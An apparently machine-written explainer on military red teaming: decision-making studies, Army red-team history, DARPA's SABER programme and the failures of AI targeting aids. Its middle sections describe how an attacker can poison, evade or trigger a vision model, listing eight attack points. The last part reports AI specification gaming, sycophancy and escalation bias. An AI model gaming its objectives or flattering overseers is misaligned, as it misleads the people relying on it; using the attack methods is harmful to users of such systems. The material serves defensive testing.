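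In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also thinks a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger, even a wrong one, frees others to think for themselves.

Management researchers have judged the devil's advocate more favourably, largely because they compared it with expert advice given without any organised conflict. Valacich and Schwenk, in an article on decisions that groups make in person or by computer, summarise earlier research in which groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on such advice. Groups also performed better with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate the plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in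 *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

These findings conflict less than they seem. An appointed critic is probably better than an expert whom nobody questions, but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. A military red team falls somewhere between the critic and the colleague. Its members have orders to look for problems, so planners can easily dismiss their objections as part of the job. But a red-team officer who has timed the pairings and concluded that two minutes is too short is raising a sincere objection. The team should report only objections its members believe, and look for people on the staff who already have doubts before assigning anyone to invent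 some. This may not work in a headquarters, where the dissenter could be a captain whose next promotion depends on the colonel he is contradicting.

The premortem has the best support of the three techniques, so it is the best choice if the division has time for only one. It fairly reliably lowers confidence, and there is decent evidence that it finds more and better risks. The evidence that it leads to better plans is thin and mixed. Mandel and colleagues complain that agencies adopted most structured techniques because they looked sensible and made little effort to test them. This is probably true of the key assumptions check and "four ways of seeing".

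None of these experiments tested a trained, independent red team. A fairly direct test would give 20 staffs the same concept of operations with ten planted flaws, lend a red team to half of the staffs, and count the flaws left in the final orders.

### Central Command and other cases from the field

The evidence about real red teams so far comes mostly from people who served on one or want to see more of them. Gerber describes two red team warnings from her time at US Central Command, which is responsible for American operations in the Middle East. In 2013 the team doubted that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban. It also argued that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, might last, when the command had based its plans on the assumption that he would soon fall in the civil war that had begun in 2011.

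The planners accepted that the team could be right about both countries, but struggled to fit the alternatives into formal plans. Gerber gives two reasons besides the lack of a requirement to tell the decision-makers. The planners had no clear way to develop a formal contingency plan unless somebody ordered one, and they had no incentive to complicate an already complex planning effort.

Assad stayed in power until December 2024. With American support, the Afghan government outlasted the international mission by more than six years, then collapsed in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving. In hindsight, the warning about Syria looks very good, and the one about Afghanistan looks good but early.

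But a former member of the team chose these two examples, more than a decade later. A team that doubted every assumption in every plan would have doubted these two as well. Judging the team's record would require seeing all of its objections, including the ones that turned out to be wrong. It is also unclear how much a contingency plan for Assad's survival would have changed, because many of the choices about Syria were political.

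Oren cites two older successes. A retired brigadier general told him that expert red-team analysis of the enemy helped the 7th Infantry Division in the 1989 invasion of Panama. Oren also treats the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings as an example of "four ways of seeing", because planners worked out how German leaders saw the Allies and invented an army to fit that view. Both operations took place long before the Army had a red-team school. They are evidence that understanding the enemy helps, which few officers would dispute, but they don't show that this requires a separate team. Oren's example of failure is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He argues that red teams could have prevented the Army from misjudging what would win the war, but nobody can test that claim.

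Millennium Challenge 2002 is probably the best-known case of an unwelcome result, though it involved a red cell rather than an analytic red team. The US military spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then attacked with large numbers of missiles and small boats and sank much of the simulated American fleet. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

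The organisers had a reasonable excuse for refloating the fleet, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in later events. The restrictions are much harder to excuse if the organisers still wanted to learn whether the American concept worked. The people in charge could set aside even a finding as vivid as a sunk fleet.

### The rise and closure of the Fort Leavenworth school

The Iraq war created much of the demand for analytic red teams. Gerber writes that after the invasion, commanders saw that in their planning they had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, underestimated sectarian violence, and not foreseen that purging members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party could feed an insurgency. The Army set up the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies to teach planners how to catch such mistakes earlier.

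Gerber and Oren date the school's founding to 2004, while the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. The Army described the school's mandate as helping students "escape the influence of Western military thought". Its teachers included Marines and people from special operations as well as soldiers. Graduates received a code, 7J, in their personnel records to show that they were trained red-team members. Within a decade, according to Gerber, many of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialist field) had adopted similar methods.

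The school closed in 2021, and Gerber writes that the Army designated no successor. Oren dates the loss of funding to October 2021 and reports that the Army moved the $2.5 million to other priorities. His source is a Forbes article from October 2020, a year earlier, so the sum is presumably what the Army expected to free up. Millennium Challenge cost about a hundred times as much, so it is hard to believe that money was the main reason.

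The Army then cut some of the posts for graduates. Garri Hendell, who had long predicted the end of the Army's red teams, reports in The Forge that the Army formally removed designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025. Oren's count of 235 positions dates from a year earlier, so the current number is probably lower. The invented division, like a real one, will therefore probably have to borrow a trained red team if it wants one.

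Hendell attributes the decline mostly to the Army's preferences. Counterinsurgency had made it important to understand unfamiliar societies, but support for studying them fell when the Army went back to preparing for large-scale combat, which he thinks it preferred. A peacetime unit also has little day-to-day use for a red team, because it spends its time on recruiting and training, where the goal is already clear. Gerber puts more weight on deadlines, limited resources and people's dislike of being challenged. She watched commanders and planners at Central Command struggle with analysis that they recognised as valid.

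Both explanations seem plausible, and they could both be true. Gerber, Hendell and Oren mention no evaluation that led to the cuts. The Army may well have closed the school without finding out whether its graduates had improved any plans. If so, the closure is not evidence that red teaming failed.

Hendell has some hope that the Army's new enthusiasm for innovation will preserve the habit of questioning, though he admits that most of its innovation work has gone into new equipment. An innovation team might well build the targeting cell a better tool, but it would have no particular reason to ask whether striking 60 targets an hour serves the commander's objective.

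### Britain's mindset and its central office

The UK also moved away from standing red teams, but it replaced them with techniques that anyone can apply to their own problems. *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), by the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, explains that the third edition of the think tank's handbook focuses on these techniques, while earlier editions concentrated on setting up formal teams.

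The ministry did, however, have a permanent team at the top. The Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gave the defence secretary independent advice. Net assessment means comparing one's own long-term strengths and weaknesses with a rival's, and the "challenge" work included red teaming and wargaming. The 2016 Chilcot report, from the official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, had recognised the need for more challenge in government decisions. According to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), the office had a core staff of about 25 in November 2023 and had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, as well as quick ones to support decisions on subjects such as Ukraine.

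These figures show that the office was busy, but not how many decisions it changed, and the ministry conceded that challenge "is not always successful". The office also invited people from across defence to send in papers that challenged current thinking. This less prominent activity may have been among its best, because it gave a hearing to people who actually disagreed, which fits well with Nemeth's results.

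The British arrangement is weak at the middle levels of command. An office that advises a minister is unlikely to look at one division's concept of operations, and the division's own planners would be checking their own work, even if they had the right mindset.

### The case for bringing red teams back

Gerber and Oren both published proposals in 2026 to restore what the US had lost. Gerber also answers planners who object that red teaming takes too long, causes friction and changes nothing.

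She argues that a false assumption takes far less time to correct in a briefing room than in a war, where the correction can take months or years. This is surely right about the false assumptions that a red team catches, but every review takes staff time, including those that find nothing important. Three-day reviews save time overall if more than one in 30 prevents a 90-day setback. That rate seems achievable for a campaign plan that a command will keep for years, but it is less obviously so for an order that a battalion must issue tonight. The time a review takes also depends on the technique, since the cadets' premortems did not slow them down. Oren, who wants red teams at every level, accepts that planning with one may take longer.

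Gerber responds to concerns about friction by saying that red teams test the logic of a plan and do not second-guess the people who wrote it. But planners who have just heard that their main assumption is wrong may not feel the difference, and she also writes that irritation "was the point". Fort Leavenworth's advice to help quietly and let the planners take the credit looks more practical, at least until the planners reject something important.

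Her own experience supports the complaint that red teaming changes nothing. She blames the process around the red team and proposes copying a rule that US intelligence agencies adopted in a 2015 revision of Intelligence Community Directive 203. The rule requires analysts to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives, and document why they set those alternatives aside. In military planning, the red team's findings would have to go to the commander, and planners would have to write down their reasons for rejecting any of them. At Central Command, this would have put the doubts about Assad in front of the people making the decision, and somebody would have had to decide whether to accept them. They might still have gone ahead, and a busy planner can reduce a written reason to a stock phrase.

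Gerber's other reforms are fairly modest. Every planner would learn to test assumptions, perhaps in a module of only two hours, with more for senior planners. Every review of a plan would include an audit of its assumptions. Forecasts would tell planners when to look again between reviews. A plan that relied on Afghan forces, for instance, might come with a running estimate of the chance that they would lose a provincial capital within a year, and the planners would have to revisit the assumption if it passed 20%. (She works at RAND, whose forecasting initiative is her example of a suitable tool.)

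Oren and Gerber disagree about how many red teams the military needs. Oren wants the Army to reopen a school and put trained people in divisions, brigades and battalions. He thinks this would be cheap, because the Army could add the 7J code to existing jobs such as plans and operations officers. He would draw red teamers from well beyond the intelligence staff, including reservists with civilian careers. Gerber would keep permanent teams for headquarters that plan continuously for major wars, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command. She thinks Africa Command or Space Command might need only an outside review during major exercises or when a plan changes. She also wants the Department of Defense to study which arrangement works where.

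The experiments support her cheaper proposals somewhat better than they support a school for every echelon. Gallop's teams of managers and engineers learned the premortem during the experiment and still did better than the brainstormers. But a short course can't make a planner independent of his own plan, and no experiment has yet measured how much that independence is worth. Written reasons for rejecting a red team's objections would also help measure this, because after a few years a command could compare the objections it had rejected with what then happened and see whether its red team had been worth listening to.

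## How does a technical red team attack an AI-enabled system?

The targeting cell assumes that the enemy cannot easily deceive the cell's AI tool or tamper with it. An analytic red team can point out that nobody has checked this, but the only real way to check is to attack the tool. The US military has attacked its own computer networks this way for many years, but it has had much less practice with systems that depend on AI.

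### The cyber test sequence

A DoD guidebook of 2020 divides cybersecurity testing into six phases. Testing begins when a system is little more than a list of requirements and ends with a mock attack on the finished product. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for companies that might bid for work on the DARPA programme of that name, set these phases beside what the department could then do for AI. (Nathaniel Bastian is the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER.)

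| Phase | What the testers do | The AI equivalent in 2025, according to Bastian |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the requirements | Find out what the system must do and what it has to withstand | Only a concept |
| Characterise the attack surface | List the places where an outsider could get data or commands in | Only a concept |
| Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses with the developer's help | Isolated efforts |
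| Adversarial developmental test | Attack the system as an enemy would, while the developer can still change the design fairly cheaply | None |
| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the system in realistic conditions, with its owners' help | None |
| Adversarial assessment | Attack it without that help, while its users try to carry out a mission | None |

The last two phases belong to the *operational test*, a trial of a system by typical users in realistic conditions, run independently of its developer.

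Testers get help in some phases and not in others because each arrangement reveals different things. A tester with design documents and a password might find ten weaknesses in a week, while an outsider might spend that week finding one way in and miss the other nine. But the tester with the password would not learn which of the ten an enemy could reach, or whether the defenders would notice an attempt. The adversarial assessment is meant to test both. It is also the phase closest to most people's idea of red teaming, although the cooperative phases should have found most of the weaknesses by then.

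### What changes when the system depends on AI

An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, so an attacker usually has to break into it to change what it does. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data; one that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, learns from a large collection of labelled pictures. An attacker may be able to mislead it without touching the software, by changing the pictures it learns from or the scene in front of the camera.

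In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker changes what a trained model sees so that it gives a wrong output. Poisoning can be very hard to notice. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes an attacker who alters a store of training data so that the model performs poorly in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges, where its developer could test it and find nothing wrong.

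Bastian used a drone with several sensors to show where an attacker could act. He marked eight points between the scene that the sensors record and the model's final output (the last column below is an inference from how such systems work):

| Point | What the attacker does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The environment, before training | Changes the scene that the sensors record, so that misleading data goes into training | After the next training run |
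| The sensors | Interferes with them directly | At once, and again later if the developer trains on the recordings |
| The feed from sensors to database | Corrupts data on its way to storage | After the next training run |
| The database | Gets in and alters stored data | After the next training run |
| The model in development | Alters the model itself | When the altered model reaches the drone |
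| The feed to the working model | Degrades the data that the model receives in use | At once |
| The working model, as a source of information | Probes it to learn how it works or to reconstruct its training data | Not directly, though it helps with other attacks |
| The environment, in use | Adds a pattern that confuses the model, or a trigger for a fault that someone planted earlier | At once |

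Half of these attacks take effect only after someone trains or delivers a new model, which may be months later. A red team that spends a week attacking the finished drone will probably miss them. To test poisoning properly, the developer has to retrain the model during the trial on data the red team has had a chance to corrupt.

An attacker can also combine several points of attack. DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that ends in a wrong or useless output. For example, a team might break into a computer to copy a model, study the copy, and use what it learned to design camouflage. The break-in does not damage the drone, but without it the camouflage might not work. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that people had concentrated too much on the model, when attackers can also exploit the environment,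 the sensors and the data links.

### From the laboratory to the field

Academic researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output. Most of their experiments gave the attacker much better conditions than a war would. The attacker typically knew every detail of the model and could adjust its input exactly. On a battlefield, the camera and the target both move, the light changes, and the sensor may process the image before the model receives it. A printed pattern that fools the model from straight ahead at noon may fail at an angle or in glare.

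For these reasons, DARPA treats the published results as an upper limit on how well such attacks would work in practice. That is probably right for individual attacks but less clearly so for combinations, because Bastian also says that nobody had yet combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model. Several mediocre attacks chained together could do more harm than any one of them did in a laboratory.

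How much the attacker knows also makes a large difference. Testers usually distinguish three levels of access. White-box access lets the attacker see everything inside the model, black-box access only lets him send inputs and look at the outputs, and grey-box access is somewhere between. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that its experiments would cover all three, as well as "hidden-box" access, which presumably doesn't even let the attacker query the model.

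Repeating an attack at several levels of knowledge about the system shows what the owner needs to keep secret. If the attack works only for a team that has a copy of the model, the owner should guard the copies. Secrecy won't help much if the attack also works for a team that knows almost nothing, and the owner then has to change the system.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Bastian told prospective contractors in March 2025 that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". In the solicitation published the same day, DARPA made the more careful claim that there was no well-developed capability or wider ecosystem for testing deployed military AI against attack. The careful version is safer to rely on, because Bastian was making the case for his own programme. DoD Manual 5000.101 already covered operational testing of AI-enabled systems, but by Bastian's account the DoD had no adequate tools for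 a red team, no proven procedures, no suitable testing ground, and no proper guidelines for certifying and accrediting the people.

SABER is DARPA's attempt to build one such team as a model for others. The team is supposed to combine four kinds of technique, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- Physical techniques change the surroundings, for instance with decoys, camouflage or printed patterns.
- Adversarial AI techniques use knowledge of how models go wrong to choose an input that will mislead one.
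- Cyber techniques give access to computers and databases, to steal information or alter it.
- Electronic warfare uses radio or other emissions to interfere with sensors and their signals.

The last two are familiar to any military red team, but DARPA allows them only when they are used to affect the AI. Its team may break into a vehicle's computer to alter the sensor data that reaches the model, which makes the vehicle steer badly. It may not take over the steering directly, because any vehicle with a computer could have that weakness. This rule is sensible for a research programme, but a real enemy would be willing to take over the steering.

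Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit to attack vehicles and drones that other developers have lent to the programme. Bastian wants to eventually have a software agent that recommends which attacks to try, based on a description of an AI system. DARPA's plan does not include building defences, but the attackers will share what they learn with the systems' owners.

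DARPA plans two exercises of nine months each:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | A ground vehicle that drives itself to a goal | A small helicopter-type drone that carries out reconnaissance or strike missions |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | The share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar | An ordinary camera, perhaps a thermal one |
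| Movement | Along the ground, on fairly predictable paths | In any direction |
| Planned location, for budgeting | West Coast | East Coast |

It isn't obvious whether the vehicle or the drone will be easier to attack. The vehicle has more sensors, and DARPA warned bidders that they would need to think about affecting several at once. But if the team knows roughly where the vehicle will drive, it knows where to put a decoy. The drone has fewer sensors to deceive but can approach from anywhere.

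The vehicle may well use software from RACER, another DARPA programme. One bidder assumed so in a question, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption. According to DARPA (2026), RACER aimed to produce algorithms, data and models that could drive any ground vehicle. If the Army adopts this software widely, a weakness that the red team finds on one truck could exist on many others.

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The team uses only existing tools in the first, to set a baseline, and the new tools in the other three. DARPA wants to find out whether a red team with the best tools assesses a system more effectively than a team without them. The design can only partly show this, because much the same team attacks the same kind of vehicle four times and would probably improve with practice even if its tools stayed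 the same. Adding a second team that kept the old tools throughout would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice, but it would cost more.

### Contracts, delays and missing results

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the work seems to have begun about three months late. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records 51 bids, lists Lockheed Martin's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. HigherGov (2026) gives the same dates for BAE Systems. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth $4.7 million and BAE Systems' is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

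In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a third contract, worth $4 million over two years. Kitware leads the development of physical attack techniques and will take part in field tests. The three contracts total up to about $12.6 million.

If DARPA's 24-month schedule began with the February contracts, the vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. By early October 2026, the team would have finished two of its four experiments with the vehicle. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from them. It may never publish many, because the exercises require a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's permission to publish.

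The missing results matter because other parts of the military are moving ahead without them. DARPA's programme page for *SABER* describes the systems under study as ones that could be in use within one to three years, so some could reach soldiers before the red team finishes testing them. The agency also calls the operational risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "largely unknown".

SABER also leaves out generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and focuses on models that classify or interpret what sensors detect. Bastian notes that industry is already red teaming language models, but the Army is interested in using them too. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an Army project to defend networks with AI agents, which are programs that take actions with little supervision. An Army official worried that vulnerable agents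 would only give attackers more targets.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA wants attacks that do a lot of damage but are also quick and cheap. It combines the three aims in a score, which Bastian calls R:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without it, so a lower P means more damage. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, using the results of the baseline experiment. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in a particular operation. More damage, less time and lower cost each shrink the bottom of the fraction and so raise R. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that takes the maximum time and money and does no damage.

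Suppose that a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 8 km/h. P is then 8/20, or 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the score is:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{0.4} = 2.5$$

If a better attack slows the vehicle to 4 km/h for the same time and money, P falls to 0.2 and R rises by a third, from 2.5 to about 3.33 (1/0.3). DARPA wants the score to be 10% above the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. For a baseline of 2.5, those targets are 2.75, 3.0 and 3.5.

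The team could reach 3.5 by slowing the vehicle to about 3.4 km/h without saving any time or money, or by leaving it at 8 km/h and cutting both time and cost by about 57%. DARPA intends this trade-off, because an attack that an enemy can repeat cheaply every day may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that takes a year to prepare. But a rise in R can't be read as a rise in damage without looking at P.

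The speeds with and without the attack have to come from the same conditions. If rain alone slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, and an attack in the rain slows it to 8, then P is 8/12, or 0.67. Comparing 8 with the dry-weather 20 would give 0.4 again and count the rain's effect as part of the attack's. This mistake would be easy to make because models often do worse in conditions that differ from their training conditions, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

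The drone exercise has a more basic problem in Bastian's slides. There he calculates P as a "negative" measure divided by an ordinary one. For the vehicle, both measures are speeds and the division works. For the drone, he lists the rate of mission failure over the rate of mission success, and the ratio then runs the wrong way. Suppose that drones complete 80% of their missions without interference, 40% under a weaker attack and 20% under a stronger one. With the same T, C and weights as before, the two methods give:

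| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 40% | 20% |
| P as success under attack ÷ success without it | 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50 | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Resulting R | 2.22 | 3.08 |
| P as failure under attack ÷ success without it | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 | 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 1.00 |
| Resulting R | 1.74 | 1.43 |

With the failure rate on top, the team would lose points for stopping more drones. If it stopped 90% of them, P would be 1.125, although P is supposed to stay between 0 and 1. In the solicitation, DARPA defines P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, and says that the team will try to reduce the drones' success rate. The success rate therefore belongs on top, and the slide probably contains a mistake.

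Bastian also calls 1/R a stand-in for "operational security risk", which is easy to misread because a lower value means a higher risk. In the vehicle example, 1/R falls from 0.4 to 0.3 when the attack gets worse for the vehicle.

### Attacking the targeting cell

SABER would not examine the division's targeting cell. The programme tests vehicles and drones, and DARPA told a bidder that it had no interest in cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes. A targeting cell is roughly such a node. But another technical red team could use SABER's method on the cell.

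Real versions of the cell are already in use. The software company Striveworks (2026) says that it helped the Army's 4th Infantry Division combine intelligence from hundreds of AI systems into a single view, and that operators processed targets 21 times faster than by hand. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but if the number of systems is even roughly right, a list of possible attack points would be very long.

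The team would begin with the requirements. Suppose the division wants at least nine in ten of the tool's proposals to name a real enemy target, and none to put a strike near friendly troops or civilians. The team would then ask the developer for a diagram of everything that feeds the tool, and look for ways to make it break either requirement:

| Where the team could act | What it would try to affect | What the two officers might see |
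|---|---|---|
| The battlefield | Which objects look like targets to the drones and radars | Plausible proposals to strike things that aren't there |
| The sensors | How much they detect | Fewer proposals, or proposals based on a single sensor |
| The data links | Whether reports arrive on time and unaltered | Pairings that are several minutes out of date |
| The databases | The lists of weapons, friendly troops and civilians | A clear map around an occupied position |
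| The training data and the model | What the tool has learned to treat as a target | A tool that works well except with one kind of vehicle |

A team working under SABER's rules would not attack the link that carries approved pairings to the guns, because the AI is no longer involved at that point. An ordinary DoD cyber team could attack it. The division should ask for that link to be included, since a false fire order is just as dangerous whether or not a model produced it.

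For the adversarial trial, the division sets up the cell on a training area with real sensors and officers, and no live ammunition. In an undisturbed hour, 54 of the tool's 60 proposals are correct. The red team then tries two attacks on different days. Decoys reduce the correct proposals to 36 an hour, and tampering with a database reduces them to 18. With the same weights as in the vehicle example, they might score as follows:

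| | Decoys | Tampering with a database |
|---|---|---|
| P | 36 ÷ 54 = 0.67 | 18 ÷ 54 = 0.33 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| R | 2.45 | 1.69 |

The decoys do half as much damage but score higher because almost any enemy could afford them. The division would be wise to deal with the decoys first, but it should not conclude that the database is safe.

The scores also depend on what the team chose to count. The tool still produced 60 proposals an hour during both attacks. If the team had measured performance by the number of proposals, P would have been 1 for both attacks, and both would have looked like complete failures.

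The officers would notice a difference only if they could tell good proposals from bad. Each officer gets about three bad proposals an hour without an attack, 12 with the decoys and 21 with the altered database. DARPA told bidders that SABER would also consider how an attack affects decisions by a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system and can step in. The cell's officers have more control than that, because nothing goes to the guns without their approval. The team should therefore record which bad pairings the tool proposed and which of those the officers approved.

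Its report might contain these findings:

| What the team did | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Put out 20 decoy vehicles | Correct proposals fell from 54 to 36 an hour | Require a second type of sensor to confirm a target |
| Changed five test records of friendly units from a clerk's account | Nobody noticed for nine hours | Let fewer people edit the records, and alert a unit when its record changes |
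| Delayed one drone's reports by four minutes | The tool treated them as current, though a vehicle at 30 km/h could have moved 2 km | Make the tool reject reports above a certain age |
| Tried for five days to alter the model | The attempt failed | None yet; try again with more time and the developer's help |

The developer or the headquarters can start on the first three repairs the next morning. The failed attack on the model is only weak evidence that the model is secure, because an enemy intelligence service might have a year to try instead of five days.

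The report would also go out of date. Striveworks says that its customers can retrain or adapt a model in minutes instead of months. This is useful when the enemy changes camouflage, but corrupted data from the field could also reach the working model the same day. Any retraining could undo a repair or create a weakness that the red team never saw. The division would need to control who can retrain the tool and with which data, keep the previous version so that it can be restored, and repeat at least the decoy test each time the model changes.

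## How do AI-assisted decisions go wrong?

Even if the division makes every repair the technical red team asked for and the enemy leaves the tool alone, the targeting cell could still send bad fire missions to the guns. Most of the ways AI-assisted decisions go wrong do not require an attacker, and in some the model works exactly as its developer intended.

Two publications describe many of these failures. A 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about the limits of AI decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focus on systems that use the most capable general-purpose models. They write that researchers have observed the technical failures on their list in experiments and that these could plausibly affect military systems, which is a weaker claim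 than saying the failures have happened in the field.

In the targeting cell, something can go wrong at each step between the sensors and the guns.

### Old records and unfamiliar conditions

The tool can only use the records it has. If a database lists a walled compound as a vehicle depot and a drone films vehicles outside it, the two sources agree, which supports proposing a strike. The proposal would be wrong if the army had moved out of the depot and somebody else had moved in.

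Errors of this kind build up slowly. Suppose a database covers 5,000 buildings, 1% of them change use each year, and nobody updates the entries. After seven years, about 7% of the entries (roughly 340) are wrong. An old entry looks the same as a new one unless the screen shows its date, so an officer cannot tell which ones are wrong.

Missing data does a different kind of harm. CSET points out that the availability of sensors can skew the data a system has on friendly and enemy forces. If the division flies three-quarters of its drones over the northern half of its area, the tool may well find three-quarters of its targets there, wherever the enemy is. The division then sends more drones north to check its strikes, and the imbalance grows.

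Even with accurate, recent data, a model can fail because of distribution shift, which CSET also warns about. A model trained to recognise tanks from summer footage may have partly learned to recognise the dust behind them. When the ground freezes, there is no dust, and the model starts to miss tanks. The officers might not notice, because the tool can still fill its quota of 60 proposals an hour with other things.

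War makes this problem worse in two ways. Combat data is scarce, as CSET notes, so the developer has little to train on. The enemy also adapts. If the division strikes vehicles in the open for a week, the enemy will park the remaining vehicles in barns, and the model's own success will have helped change the battlefield on which it is used. The result may look much the same as if somebody had attacked the model, although nobody has.

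Some predictions are more reliable than others when the setting changes. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those that involve people, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observable data. A tool that calculates where a shell will land should work about as well in a new country, once it has the local weather, but one that predicts what an enemy commander will do next may not. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a system whose developer rewards it for decisions that fit existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

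### A measurable stand-in for the commander's aim

A division commander wants to prevent a counter-attack. Developers can't label drone footage "prevented a counter-attack", so they score the AI tool on something easier to count, such as confirmed hits.

Suppose a strike on a parked lorry produces a confirmed hit nine times in ten, and a strike on a bridging vehicle under trees only five times in ten. A tool that maximises confirmed hits will put the lorries first. But if the enemy must cross a river to counter-attack, the commander might consider one bridging vehicle worth ten lorries. A strike on the bridging vehicle is then worth more than five times as much as a strike on a lorry (0.5 × 10 = 5, against 0.9). Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a very similar case, which they call specification gaming, where a system learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

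The US military made this mistake in Vietnam without any AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used the enemy body count to measure progress because capturing territory meant little in that war. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Even an honest count would have been weak evidence of how determined the Viet Cong were to continue. Only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure, according to a work by General Douglas Kinnard that Gallitelli cites.

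An AI tool could repeat both problems. If units overstate the results of their strikes and the developer retrains the tool on their reports, the tool will learn to propose more of the strikes whose results they overstate. Training the tool on officers' past approvals has a similar flaw, because it rewards proposals that officers like, including those with a reassuringly low estimate of civilian harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this tendency, which AI researchers call sycophancy, among the failures that could affect military systems. They also warn that a system may favour escalation if it optimises for tactical results and gives too little weight to political ones. They cite research in which language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure.

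### Confidence that the evidence doesn't support

An officer's screen might show an object labeled as an enemy launcher with 96% confidence. That figure is only useful if about 96 in 100 objects labeled as launchers with that confidence are launchers.

A tool can easily overstate a probability by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a launcher is present before any reports come in, and a report of a launcher is three times as likely if one is there. One report raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 27:1, or 96%. But if all three reports come from the same drone picture and reached the tool through different databases, they count as one report, and the probability is still 75%. A tool that treats them as independent would show 96%, which implies that one in 28 such "launchers" is something else, when the correct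 figure is about one in four.

Language models can also write fluent justifications for wrong answers. CSET warns that they may present incorrect information confidently, invent reasons for it and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. This matters for targeting because, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. An officer with two minutes to decide may find a well-written paragraph more persuasive than a bare number, even if it contains no extra evidence.

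More data would not fix every case. CSET calls some uncertainty irreducible, such as the answer to "What will the enemy do?" A system that answers this question with a percentage to one decimal place overstates how much anyone can know.

### Automation bias

Even if the screen shows uncertainty accurately, the officer may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This could easily happen in the targeting cell, because when the tool is right nine times in ten, most checks find no error. An officer who spends two minutes telephoning a unit about a pairing usually learns that the pairing was fine.

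Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the bias is especially dangerous when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, because the operator has less to verify separately. They add that people more readily accept a recommendation that matches their expectations. Over time, officers may also lose the ability to do the analysis themselves, which would undermine the cell's plan to return to manual work if the tool fails.

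The bias can cancel out improvements in the tool. Suppose the tool makes six wrong proposals an hour and the officers catch 80% of them, so 1.2 an hour get through. The developer then halves the error rate to three an hour. If the officers relax and catch only half of those, 1.5 an hour get through, which is more than before the improvement.

### Too little time to review

An officer can be properly suspicious of the tool and still not have time to check it. Here the division decides that the cell works well and doubles the output to 120 pairings an hour, with the same two officers. The catch rates are invented:

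| | 60 pairings an hour | 120 pairings an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairings (10%) | 6 | 12 |
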